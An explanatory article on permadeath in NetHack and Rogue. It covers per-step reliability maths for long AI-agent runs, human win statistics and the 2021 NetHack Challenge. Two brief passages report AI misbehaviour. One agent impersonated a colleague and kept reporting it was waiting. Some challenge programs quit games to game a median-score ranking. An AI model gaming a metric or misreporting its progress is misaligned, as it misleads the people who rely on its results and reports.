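# Permadeath and irreversible mistakes in long roguelike games played by AI agents

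## What is permadeath, and what does a full roguelike run involve?

Roguelikes are computer games named after *Rogue*, a dungeon game from 1980. The player guides a single character through a dungeon laid out on a grid, often drawn in plain text characters, and nothing moves until the player gives a command. The program builds a new dungeon for each game from a random number called the seed, so a map from an earlier game is useless in the next one. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) describes the genre as one of exploration, resource management and constant discovery, in which most games are extremely hard to win even once. Much of the difficulty comes from permadeath, the rule that a dead character is gone for good and the player must start a new game. A run is one game, from its first turn until the character dies or the player wins or abandons it.

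NetHack, first released in 1987, is the most important roguelike for research on AI agents. Its developers still update it, and version 5.0.0, released in May 2026, has more than 3,100 fixes and changes, according to LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026). The main AI experiments used the older 3.6 series.

Much of the game is hidden from the player. The screen shows only what the character can see or remembers, and monsters keep moving out of sight. Doors and passages may be secret. A new potion appears under a description such as "pink potion", and the player has to work out what it does from its price, by experiment or by drinking it. Each new game shuffles these descriptions. Any item may also be cursed, which can make a helpful object harmful. There are over 450 items and 580 kinds of monster to learn about, and a player who dies takes only general knowledge into the next run. *Beating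 the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading the program's source code to learn how to win as practically a rite of passage.

Küttler and colleagues use the level where the character must cross water to get past Medusa to show how the game's rules interact. A player who doesn't already know these rules will probably learn them by dying. The water rusts armour and wipes the writing off scrolls, and a kraken may drown the character. Greasing the armour stops the kraken from getting a grip, but if the can of grease is cursed, the grease gets on the character's hands and the weapon slips out. On the far side, one look at Medusa kills, so the character should arrive with a towel over the eyes or a mirror in hand.

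### Why the game deletes its own saved games

NetHack does let people stop for the night. Saving writes the game to a file and quits. On the next start the program loads the file and then deletes it, as NetHackWiki, the players' encyclopedia, explains, so there is only ever one live copy of a run. Players can get round this by copying the file first and restoring the copy when something goes wrong. They call the practice save scumming and regard it as cheating. (A stored copy of this kind, from which play can resume after a failure, is a save state.)

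Permadeath goes back to *Rogue*. Its first version had no way to save. When the developers added saving, they found players reloading the same file until they got the result they wanted, which the developers had not intended. They changed the program to delete the file on loading, and nearly every descendant does the same. NetHack offers beginners an explore mode for practising with less risk. NetHackWiki's *Save scumming* lists one exception to permanent death in the ordinary game, the amulet of life saving, which revives its wearer once and crumbles to dust.

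Permadeath changes what counts as good play because the player can't reload after a mistake. If a player who can reload wins a fight nine times in ten, it is worth taking for almost any reward, since a loss means replaying only a few minutes. Under permadeath, the same loss can erase days of work, so a sensible player walks away or comes back stronger. Reloading also lets a player drink an unknown potion, note the effect, and then reload to get the potion back. Without reloading, the player has to use up the potion and accept its effects, or go without knowing what it does.

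A player who isn't racing loses fairly little by resting, retreating, taking a longer route or using a thousand turns to get better armour. According to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, players normally have only death to avoid, but for speedrunners delay is just as bad, and good players find their cautious habits hard to shed.

### What keeps a character alive

Hit points measure how much more damage a character can take, and the character dies when they reach zero. They return slowly over time, so a character can heal by waiting somewhere quiet. Some dangers, such as drowning and Medusa's gaze, can kill a character regardless of how many hit points remain.

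Hunger stops a player from waiting forever. A NetHack character who goes without food grows weak, then faints, then starves. An egg feeds a character for 80 turns, according to NetHackWiki's *NetHack units*.

Players use escape items in emergencies. A scroll of teleportation moves the character to another part of the level, and a wand of digging opens a hole to the level below. These are consumables, which either get used up or need a long wait before they work again. Prayer is also a consumable in this sense. A character close to death or weak with hunger can pray, and a god in a good mood will fix the problem at once, but praying again too soon angers the god. Players commonly wait about a thousand turns between prayers. A reader's comment under the LWN notice describes a Valkyrie who lost her belongings to nymphs, prayed while fainting from hunger, received only her god's displeasure and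 died soon afterwards.

### The course of a winning game

The player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon of about fifty levels, carry it back up and out, and offer it on the right altar. Players call this ascension because the character becomes a demigod.

A new character has a few possessions, usually a pet, and so few hit points that a short run of bad luck can kill it on the first level. It gains experience and finds its first decent equipment on the early levels. Two optional side branches help with this. The Gnomish Mines contain a town with shops, and Sokoban is a series of boulder puzzles with a valuable item at the end. A third branch, the Quest, is compulsory in normal play and differs by profession. The character can enter it only after building up a good enough record of conduct, which takes at least 2,000 turns, so any ordinary win takes at least that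 long.

Medusa's island and then the castle are further down the main dungeon. The castle has a garrison and a wand of wishing, which lets the player fill gaps in what players call the ascension kit, the set of protections a character needs for the rest of the game. Players have long treated the castle as a turning point. In an old newsgroup thread, *Late game motivation*, one person who replied to nonobots said that a character who can survive the castle can survive everything in the region beneath it, and that people die there because of gaps in their kit. She wrote with some bitterness, having lost a number of monks at the castle.

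Gehennom, the game's underworld, lies below. There the player needs to get a candelabrum from Vlad's Tower and the Book of the Dead from the Wizard of Yendor's tower. According to NetHackWiki's *Ascension run*, the last stage of the game begins when the player has the book. The player uses these two objects and a bell from the Quest to perform a ritual on one particular square near the bottom. This opens the way to the sanctum, where a high priest holds the Amulet.

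The character then has to climb all the way back up. The Wizard returns from the dead at intervals to attack, and a "mysterious force" sometimes sends the character back down when it tries to go up. The exit at the top leads to the four Elemental Planes and then to the Astral Plane, with no way back into the dungeon. The Astral Plane has several altars and three of the Horsemen of the Apocalypse. To win, the player must offer the Amulet at the altar of the character's own god, and offering it at the wrong altar forfeits the win on the last command of the game.

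Another player in the same newsgroup thread reported needing fewer than 6,000 turns after completing the preparations, including fewer than 500 on the final planes. Given the usual length of a win, this means most turns are spent preparing.

### Turns, actions and model calls

Most first wins in NetHack take between 50,000 and 100,000 turns, according to NetHackWiki, though a careful player who knows the game's secrets can finish in under 50,000. On nethack.alt.org, a large public server, 10% of the accounts that have ever won have a win in under 24,450 turns, and 1% have one in under 10,450. A newsgroup discussion that included Moore (2006) gives figures for one tournament, in which winning games took a median of 40,000 turns, with the fastest sixth under 23,700 and the slowest sixth over 64,300. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes the first recorded win by a language model, which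 took 37,140 turns, well within the range between those two figures.

Research papers often give larger numbers. Küttler and colleagues put expert wins at tens of thousands of turns and average wins at hundreds of thousands, which does not fit the players' records. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives hundreds of thousands of "steps" in its text but 10,000 to 100,000 turns in a table. Some of the disagreement arises because "step" can mean three different things.

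A turn is a unit of game time, an action is one command to the game, and a model call is one request to a language model. Suppose a character stands thirty squares from a staircase with nothing dangerous in view. In one model call, the model returns a plan to check the inventory, walk to the stairs and go down. The harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its commands, then sends three actions. Checking the inventory takes no game time, the walk takes about thirty turns and the descent takes one, so the turn counter rises by about 31.

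A game can also take more steps than turns. NetHackWiki lists many commands that use no game time, such as reading old messages or looking at a distant object, and a very fast character sometimes gets an extra move within a turn. Some programs count key presses instead of commands, so drinking a potion takes two steps, one for the command and one for the potion's letter. Even so, a 40,000-turn win would need an average of five key presses per turn to reach 200,000 steps. Managing a large inventory carefully could use that many for a while, but long walks and rests lower the average. "Hundreds of thousands of steps" is best taken as a high estimate of key presses, and it is wrong as a count of turns in a typical win.

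The difference between actions and calls can be just as large for language models. *Leaderboard*, a web page of results from May 2026, lists key presses and model calls (labelled "agent turns") for small models playing the original *Rogue*. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Flash pressed 397 keys in 49 calls, or about eight keys per call. In another, GPT-5.4-mini pressed 364 keys in 349 calls. The second run was about seven times as long as the first when measured in calls, though the two were nearly equal in key presses.

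The choice also determines how often the model can change its plan. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes NetPlay, an early NetHack agent in which the model picks from a set of ready-made skills and ordinary code works out the individual moves. This greatly reduces the number of model calls, but if a monster appears halfway down a corridor, the code has to detect it and stop, because the model isn't monitoring each move.

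### How researchers connect agents to the game

The standard way to connect an AI agent to NetHack is the NetHack Learning Environment, which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020. It runs NetHack 3.6.6 with the rules unchanged and converts the screen into numbers that represent the map, the latest message, the inventory, and statistics such as hit points and hunger. The agent then chooses one of 93 actions, made up of 16 movements and 77 other commands. Researchers can fix the seed and train an agent however they like, but the evaluation rules forbid save scumming once testing begins. Küttler and colleagues would consider the environment solved only when an agent ascends ten times in a row, without retries, on unseen seeds and with randomly chosen characters. BALROG, which Paglieri and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a suite of six game environments for language models, of which NetHack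 is the hardest. It converts the screen into an English description and a text map, and the model chooses one action at a time based on its last 16 observations. If the reply is not a valid action, the model receives an error message and the software makes a default move, which in NetHack can still use up a turn. None of the models they tested came close to winning, and the game's own score is a poor measure of how far a player has got, so the designers used records of human games to measure partial progress. According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, an agent's score reflects how often people who reached the same dungeon depth or experience level went on to win.

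## How reliable must each step be to survive a whole run?

A NetHack character can be very safe on any single turn and still have little chance of finishing, because a game has so many turns. Suppose the character has the same chance p of living through each one. It lives through two turns with probability p × p and through three with p × p × p. Its survival probability, the chance that the run is still going after T turns, is therefore

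S = p^T

The same reasoning gives the length of run a player can reach. Choose a success rate s, and let H be the number of turns at which the survival probability has fallen to s. Then p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, and so

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models on long tasks, with p as the chance of getting one step right. At 99% accuracy, the chance of a run without any mistake falls below one half at the 69th step. When p is close to 1, ln p is very nearly −(1 − p), so the run length with an even chance of no mistakes is about 0.693 divided by the risk per step. Cutting the risk to a tenth therefore makes that length about ten times as long: 693 steps at 99.9%, 6,931 at 99.99% and about 69,300 at 99.999%. The last improvement adds more than 62,000 steps, although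 it raises accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small for most tests to detect. The illusion in the title is that such progress looks negligible on single steps, even though it can greatly extend how long a model runs without a mistake.

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that earlier steps have no effect on later ones, and that a single error ends the run. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to illustrate the point. None of them holds in NetHack, and dropping them changes the answer a great deal.

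### The figures for a 37,140-turn game

The language model's win that Kenny reported took 37,140 turns. For a game of that length, the formula allows the following risks.

| Share of runs that finish | Fatal turns allowed | Safety per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | one in 53,600 | 99.9981% |
| 90% | one in 352,500 | 99.9997% |
| 99% | one in 3.7 million | 99.99997% |

To raise its win rate from 50% to 90%, a player must make its risk of dying on each turn between six and seven times smaller. Going from 90% to 99% requires another tenfold reduction.

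An agent that survives each turn with 99.99% probability finishes a 37,140-turn run only about 2.4% of the time, and half of its runs end before turn 7,000. At 99.9%, its chance of finishing is about one in 14 quadrillion. Küttler and colleagues require ten wins in a row to call NetHack solved, a far stricter standard than one win. If each win took 37,140 turns, an agent would need to limit its risk of dying to about one in 536,000 per turn to have an even chance of ten straight wins.

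A single win is much weaker evidence of how safely a player plays. Kenny's agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won on its third attempt. An agent with a 99.99% chance of surviving each turn would win at least one of three games about 7% of the time, so the result suggests that the agent's chance was higher but doesn't rule out 99.99%.

### When only some decisions are dangerous

Walking down an empty corridor is not as risky as fighting at the bottom of the dungeon. To allow for this, replace the fixed risk with a hazard rate, the chance that the run ends at the next turn given that it has lasted until now. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the general formula. If λ₁ is the hazard rate on the first turn, λ₂ on the second, and so on, then

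S = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T)

As long as each hazard is small, the chance of finishing a run depends almost entirely on their total, however the risk is spread across the turns. A total of 0.69 gives an even chance of finishing, and a total of 0.105 gives 90%. A fight that the character wins nine times in ten adds 0.105 to the total, so a player who hopes to finish 90% of games can take one such fight and no other risk in the entire run.

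In an extreme case, a run contains 200 dangerous decisions and every other turn is perfectly safe. An even chance of finishing then requires about 99.65% safety on each dangerous decision, or one fatal choice in 289. A 90% chance requires one in 1,900. These standards are demanding, but much less strict than one in 53,600. A player with 99.99% safety per dangerous decision would finish 98% of runs, compared with 2.4% for a player with 99.99% safety per turn.

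Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a formula of this kind for text written by language models. They argue that only 5% to 10% of the tokens, the word fragments that make up a text, really depend on distant context, and that the rest are easy. With k key tokens out of n, and separate error rates for the two groups,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

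The second factor, the chance of surviving the quiet turns, also matters. If the NetHack player with an even chance of surviving 200 dangerous decisions also faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying on each of the other 36,940 turns, the chance of finishing drops only from 50% to 48%. With a risk of one in 100,000 on those turns, it drops to 35%. So the dangerous-decisions model helps only if the quiet turns are very safe, which is hard to achieve for an agent that walks automatically while monsters wander out of sight. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The figure of 200 used here is also an illustration, and the true number surely differs from run to run.

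The two models also imply different risks for waiting. If every turn carries a one in 53,600 risk of death, a thousand-turn rest ends almost 2% of runs. If only certain decisions are dangerous, resting adds almost no risk and may make the next decision safer. The second model fits how experienced players behave. It also implies that players can improve their chances by facing fewer dangerous decisions. If a player survives each one 99.65% of the time, facing 100 instead of 200 raises the chance of finishing from 50% to 71%.

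Surviving a whole run depends on recognising danger in time. Suppose an agent faces 200 dangerous decisions in each run. It recognises 190 of them and handles those perfectly, but mistakes the other ten for routine moves and survives each with 95% probability. It will finish only about 60% of its runs.

### What counts as a step, and what counts as fatal

A per-step reliability figure means little unless a step is defined as a turn, a key press or a model call. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), a report on a competition for NetHack-playing programs, gives the length of a winning game as "100,000s of steps". To have an even chance of surviving 200,000 key presses, an agent can make a fatal one no more than once in 289,000 on average. If the same game took 5,000 model calls, the limit would be one fatal call in 7,200. An agent that is 99.99% safe per call would finish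 about 61% of such games, but at 99.99% per key press it would almost never finish.

Step counts are also hard to compare between different kinds of task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body in a simulated world may break down after a few actions, while web-browsing agents stay dependable at similar step counts. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and then waited. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage.

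An error is fatal in S = p^T if it makes winning impossible, whether or not the character dies. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four Gemini agents died 605 times on the way to beating the game, or once every 2.7 minutes for 27 hours. If those deaths had counted as fatal, the formula would have predicted certain failure, but Minecraft characters come back after dying, so the agents lost time and belongings and the run continued. In NetHack, a character can be alive and healthy but have no way left to win, so counting only deaths overstates the chance of ascending.

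### Mistakes that a character can survive

Most mistakes in NetHack don't kill the character, although Ryan and colleagues' phrase "brutal intolerance for error" fairly describes how the game feels. A character with plenty of hit points can walk into a bad fight, lose some of them and back out.

Suppose a character dies only after three errors in a row, one good turn undoes any earlier errors, and the player errs independently on 1% of turns. The probability that three given turns are all errors is 0.01³, or one in a million. A game of 37,140 turns has about that many places where such a streak could begin, so the expected number of fatal streaks is about 0.037, and the character survives about 96% of the time. The survival rate changes greatly with the number of consecutive errors needed to kill the character.

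| Errors in a row needed to kill | Chance of surviving 37,140 turns at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 99.96% |

The player in the third row makes about 370 mistakes in a typical game and nearly always survives, because it has spare hit points to absorb them. Without that margin, any mistake would be fatal, and the player would need an error rate of one in a million, ten thousand times lower, to survive as often. Halving the error rate to 0.5% would still mean certain death over 37,140 turns. This is a reason to keep spare hit points rather than rely on flawless moves.

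The 96% survival rate depends on the margin coming back at once, but in NetHack hit points return slowly. If the character dies whenever three errors fall within any ten turns, survival drops to about 30%. If the window is twenty turns, survival is below 1%. The player's error rate is 1% throughout, but with slower recovery the character is more often still hurt from the last mistake when the next one comes, which is a strong reason to rest before going on.

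Escape items also improve survival, since each one cancels a single fatal error before it is used up. A player with 99.99% safety per turn can expect about 3.7 otherwise fatal errors in a full game. Without escape items, this player finishes 2.4% of runs. Three items raise that to 49%, and five raise it to 83%. Reaching 49% without items would require making these errors about five times less often.

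An item in the pack helps only if the agent realises that it is about to die. If it notices only half of these emergencies in time, the three items raise the finishing rate to about 14% instead of 49%. Some deaths also leave no time to act. Hit points or a scroll of teleportation can't save a character who has already met Medusa's gaze, so the player needs the right protection against such dangers beforehand.

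Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% survive. Clean runs become contaminated at the same rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from finding and repairing errors. The rates are invented, and even with recovery, almost every run would fail within a few thousand steps.

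### When one mistake makes the next more likely

The calculation for three errors in a row multiplied 1% by itself twice, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the player errs on 1% of turns after a good turn but on 10% of turns after a bad one. The average error rate would be 1.1%, which is hard to tell apart from 1%, but the chance of surviving the game would fall from 96% to about 2.5%.

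False beliefs produce errors that cluster in this way. An agent might wrongly believe that 300 turns is a long enough wait between prayers, when players normally leave about a thousand. If it prays too early in one emergency and survives, it will do the same in the next, and all of its early prayers will come from the same mistaken belief. Similarly, after the agent in the software company misdirected its message, it spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) make the general point in *Beyond pass@1* that a confused agent tends to stay confused.

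Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate the logs. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, we can't tell from these figures how often agents notice a false belief, correct it and go on to succeed. Wang and colleagues also cite results for an older coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may arise because harder tasks cause both the first failure and the later ones. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by planting wrong answers in a model's history. The planted errors led to further errors, though not in models trained to reason before answering.

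Correlation also limits what an agent can gain from checking its moves by vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with enough disks to need over a million moves. At a 1% error rate, a model working alone would be expected to fail after about 100. They instead drew repeated answers for each move until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and finished without an error. If each vote is right with probability p and the required lead is k, then in the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing correctly is

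1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate and the agent chooses a move only once it leads by three votes, the choice is wrong about once in a million moves. That gives 96% survival over 37,140 turns, the same as for a character who dies only after three errors in a row, because in both cases three independent errors must occur together.

However, votes from the same model are often not independent. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips, which differ from one sample to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which make every sample fail in the same way. If a model is wrong about when it is safe to pray in NetHack, a hundred samples from it will all favor praying too soon. Meyerson and colleagues discard answers whose form suggests confused reasoning, partly to reduce correlated errors, but a confident false belief about the game may not show in an answer's form. Voting is also easier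 to apply in the Towers of Hanoi, where each position has a known best move, than in NetHack, where several moves may be reasonable. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting, even on a simple running-sum task.

Dependence between errors can raise the share of runs that finish. Suppose an agent has a false belief that matters in only one dungeon out of ten. Its risk of a fatal turn is about one in 1,100 in that dungeon and one in 100,000 in the other nine. Averaged across dungeons, its risk on the first turn is one in 10,000, the same as for the player with 99.99% safety. That player finishes 2.4% of runs, while this agent finishes about 62%, because most of its risk is concentrated in the one game in ten that it almost always loses. In the rest, it is ten times as safe per turn as that player. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu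 (2026) find a similar split in practice between runs that go well and runs that derail badly. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Safer play in the nine good dungeons would gain the agent with the false belief some wins, but it will keep dying in the tenth until it corrects that belief.

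## When do runs end, and what ends them?

People win about one in 220 NetHack games on public servers. NetHack Scoreboard's *Combo Difficulty* (2026), a table drawn from the servers' logs, lists 42,925 wins in 9,498,108 games up to April 2026.

That figure makes players look worse than they are, because most of those games were never serious attempts. NetHack Scoreboard's *Death Reasons*, a slightly older count, lists 4,559,831 games that ended with "quit" and 1,928,311 with "escaped", meaning the character left by the dungeon's entrance without winning. Many players check a new character's starting items and abandon the game at once if they don't like them. Without the quits and escapes, the win rate is roughly 1.5%, though some of the players who quit were probably about to die anyway. In a set of nethack.alt.org records that leaves out only games abandoned within ten turns, 1.46% of games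 end in a win.

### How many deaths could a better player avoid?

The best players win far more often. *Marvin. I hate Marvin* (vapidave, 2010), a MetaFilter post, quoted a win rate of 81.4% for a player called marvin. The longest winning streak in NetHackWiki's *Notable players* is 61 games, by Tariru, who broke Adeon's record of 29. Another player, Grasshopper, won 19 in a row without writing "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters when engraved on the floor. Players of other roguelikes have similar streaks. In one Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup tournament, according to the game's developers, one player won all 22 games and another won 20 in a row.

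Tariru's streak limits how many of the average player's losses bad luck can explain, since every player gets dungeons from the same random generator. Suppose one dungeon in ten were unwinnable even for a perfect player. That player would have only about a 2% chance of winning 61 games in a row at some point in 200 games, and Tariru won roughly 200 games in one year. If one dungeon in twenty were unwinnable, the chance would be about 30%. Therefore, probably no more than about 5% of dungeons are unwinnable. If the best players can win 95% of games and the average player wins 1.5%, about 95% of the average player's losses were winnable at the start.

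An expert could have won these games, but a beginner who didn't know about the danger ahead might not have. The estimate could also be too high, because a record reflects the luckiest stretch among many players, and players who abandon poor starts are left with easier games than average.

One player's history gives more direct evidence because it compares games played by the same person. DoktorL has won 214 of 931 games, or 23%, according to NetHack Scoreboard. (The site's own figure is 4.4% because it also counts 3,882 abandoned starts.) Yet DoktorL won 17 games in a row during a tournament in November 2023. A player with a steady 23% chance of winning would win all of any given 17 games about once in 70 billion tries, so DoktorL must have played many of the other games differently. Growing experience doesn't explain the difference, because DoktorL lost seven of fifteen games in 2026, although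 those games used newer versions of NetHack. Greater care during the tournament seems the most likely reason.

Other strong players have uneven records. One has 219 wins in 1,771 games, according to NetHack Scoreboard, and another has 202 wins in 415 games across NetHack and its variants. A third won seven games in a row, then died on turn 48 of the next game after eating a rotten kobold corpse.

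Experts also rely heavily on the game's safety tools. A post by vapidave celebrates a win that took marvin 143 tries, because he had given up prayer, scrolls, weapons and wishes, among other things.

### Early deaths and a second peak

Most NetHack games end within a few thousand turns. *Analyzing NetHack data, part 1*, a post on the blog Econometrics and Free Software, covers 322,485 games played on a public server between 2001 and 2018. A quarter of them ended by turn 871, half by turn 1,818 and three quarters by turn 3,582, which is a tenth of the length of an ordinary win.

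These figures give hazard rates of about 28% of surviving games per thousand turns in the first stretch, 35% in the second and 32% in the third. If a third of the surviving games had kept ending every thousand turns, only about one game in 11 million would have reached turn 40,000, and the servers' entire history would have produced about one win. So the risk must fall a great deal later in the game. If a quarter of games are still going at turn 3,582 and 1.5% end in a win at around turn 40,000, the average risk in between is about 7% per thousand turns. This is a rough estimate because it combines two different sets of games.

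A few very long games inflate the average game length of 4,495 turns. The longest lasted 6,860,357 turns and more than 7,500 hours of real time, so its player could evidently stay alive almost indefinitely without winning. It ended when the character drowned with all 362 hit points intact.

In the nethack.alt.org records, the odds of winning also improve for characters who get far. About 2.06% of games reach Gehennom, 1.60% get as far as taking the Amulet, and 1.46% end in a win. So about 71% of characters who enter Gehennom go on to win, as do about 91% of those who pick up the Amulet. This fits the old newsgroup view of the castle as a turning point, although characters who get that far usually have skilled players.

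Danger does not fall steadily with depth. Econometrics and Free Software found that level 7 was the deadliest, with over 35% of the characters who reached it dying there. That percentage is probably too high because the calculation treats the level where a character died as the deepest it reached. A character who had been to level 20 but died on level 5 is therefore counted as never having reached level 7. The calculation also combines the main dungeon with side branches at the same depth.

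The original *Rogue* has a clearer second peak in deaths. Roguelike Gallery's *Statistics of Early Roguelikes* (2015) describes two groups of games on its public server. In the first, the character dies on the first three dungeon levels, usually before gaining any experience levels. Characters who avoid this usually survive to about level 8, where deaths rise again. Fewer characters reach level 8 than level 5, so if more die there, the risk to each character must be higher. The middle group shrank in later versions of *Rogue*, which the game's developers had made harder. Nobody had won in over a thousand games on the server. In older research on Rog-O-Matic, a program that played *Rogue*, one win in about 60 games counted as excellent.

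### The commonest killers

Jackals have killed 67,063 NetHack characters, more than any other monster in NetHack Scoreboard's list. Dwarves have killed 65,532 and soldier ants 57,913, followed by gnome lords, small mimics, sewer rats and giant bats. These seven monsters account for only about one death in six, and the list includes hundreds of other causes.

Death counts combine how dangerous a monster is with how many characters meet it, so they are a poor guide to what will threaten an agent that survives the early levels. Jackals are much weaker than Medusa, but nearly every character meets them while it still has few hit points. Very few characters reach Medusa, whose gaze accounts for only 1,055 deaths.

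The logs also list the monster that struck the last blow as the cause of death, though it may have had little to do with the real mistake. NetHackWiki's *Game stages* warns about the floating eye, which cannot directly hurt anyone but often paralyses a character who hits it, sometimes for several hundred turns. Any weak monster that wanders by can then kill the character. The logs list 901 characters as killed by a jackal while frozen by a monster's gaze, and another 1,348 as killed by a jackal after fainting from hunger. Some deaths involve no monster, including 7,860 characters who died from kicking a wall and 2,506 who choked on a food ration.

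Some players die on purpose as a joke. The list has 48,370 characters who slipped while mounting a saddled pony, more than the 39,843 who won by ascending. NetHackWiki's page on notable players describes pots164, who ends most games this way, on the first turn if possible, because he finds the message funny. In 2023 alone, NetHack Scoreboard recorded 9,157 such deaths and 1,843 wins. Anyone using these logs to work out what is dangerous to a careful player needs to remove such games first.

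### How programs died in the 2021 NetHack Challenge

The programs in the 2021 competition often died of hunger, which rarely kills human players. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* gives causes of death for eight finalists, four that followed hand-written rules and four that relied on trained neural networks, with up to 12,288 games for each. Starvation ended about 5% of the games played by AutoAscend, the winning rule-based program. In records of games played by humans, starvation accounts for about 0.5% of deaths.

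Hunger did even more damage by making characters faint. AutoAscend's characters fainted at some point in 93% of games, and in 32% the recorded cause of death included fainting from lack of food. Its rules were to eat fresh corpses first, then carried rations, and to pray only if the character was already fainting and at least 500 turns had passed since the last prayer. Prayer works as soon as a character is weak from hunger, so waiting for fainting left little room for error.

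Some teams kept weak characters on the top levels, where monsters are less dangerous but food soon runs out. The organisers suspected this was another reason characters starved.

The scoring system also affected how games ended. Because no program ascended, the ranking depended on the median score, and some programs quit a game once they had enough points to avoid running out of time. The top trained agent quit 46% of its games, the second-best rule-based program 44%, and AutoAscend 34%. These percentages don't measure how well the programs survived.

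The programs differed greatly in how they handled food poisoning. The fourth-placed rule-based program contracted it in 633 games and died of it in 630, while the third-placed one contracted it in 526 and died of it in only 215. Prayer may explain the difference, since a successful prayer cures food poisoning, but the organisers' figures don't show what each program did after contracting it.

A falling death count for one cause may also mean that something else now kills the character first. Küttler and colleagues trained agents in 2020 and found that deaths from starvation and traps became less common during training. They attributed this mostly to the agents going deeper and fighting more, so that monsters killed them before hunger or a trap could. Gnome lords, chameleons and even mind flayers became more prominent killers. In some training tasks the agents quickly learned to avoid eating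 rotten corpses, but food poisoning became prominent again towards the end of training.

### Why the risk falls even if no player improves

The fall in risk over a long game could happen even if no player became safer, because weak players die early and strong players make up a growing share of those left.

Suppose 90% of players are weak and face a 50% risk of death in every thousand turns, while the other 10% are strong and face a 2% risk. At the start, the pooled risk is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 45%. After 5,000 turns, only 3% of the weak players are still alive, compared with 90% of the strong ones. Strong players make up about three quarters of the survivors, so the pooled risk has dropped to 13%, even though no player has improved.

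| Turns survived | Games still going | Weak players among survivors | Risk over the next thousand turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 82% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 21% | 54% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 12% | 24% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 1% | 2.5% |

By turn 37,140, the length of the language model's win, about 4.7% of the games would still be going, almost all of them played by strong players. Each player's risk is the same as it was on the first turn, but a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that a character who survives 10,000 turns has become nearly twenty times safer.

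Weak players dropping out can only lower the pooled risk. When the risk rises or stays level, something else must be making the game more dangerous. In the NetHack records, weak players kept dropping out, but the risk stayed at around a third per thousand turns until turn 3,582, most likely because characters were going deeper before they were strong enough. The loss of weak players can't explain the second peak in *Rogue* either.

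Finding out whether players really become safer requires following the same player through different stages of the game. Four of DoktorL's fifteen games in 2026 ended in death within the first 2,000 turns, on turns 8, 97, 116 and 1,875. Of the eleven characters who got past that point, only one died before turn 25,000, when a giant eel drowned it. Two more died after turn 34,000, one of them on the Astral Plane while carrying the Amulet, and the other eight won. DoktorL's risk of dying was about 14% per thousand turns in the first 2,000 turns and then well under 1% until turn 25,000. That drop can't come from weaker players leaving the sample, because all fifteen games are by the same player. It fits NetHackWiki's description of the midgame as a phase with less pressure to survive. Fifteen games are very few, though, and DoktorL may have played some of them more carelessly than others from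 the first turn.

Sorting can also happen within a single program's results, because some characters are much stronger than others. AutoAscend had a median score of 5,300 across all professions, but one in twenty of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000. Its risk of death, pooled across professions, would therefore tend to fall during a game as weaker professions, such as Tourists and Healers, died off, even if the program played no better late in a game than at the start. Comparing games with the same profession would remove this source of error, but differences between dungeons would remain.

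## How does a small mistake become one that cannot be undone?

Irreversible mistakes in NetHack fall into three groups. Some kill the character at once. Others leave it alive but without something it may never get back, such as a wish or a god's goodwill. The rest are chains of small errors, each of which the player could have repaired before making the next.

The cockatrice, a small monster whose skin turns anyone who touches it to stone, is the standard example of instant death. A character who punches one with bare hands dies on that move, even at full health, unless they are already wearing an amulet of life saving. Gloves make the same punch safe. A cockatrice's hiss can also start a slower petrification that takes a few turns, which gives the victim time to pray. NetHackWiki ranks this condition as the most urgent of the troubles that prayer can cure.

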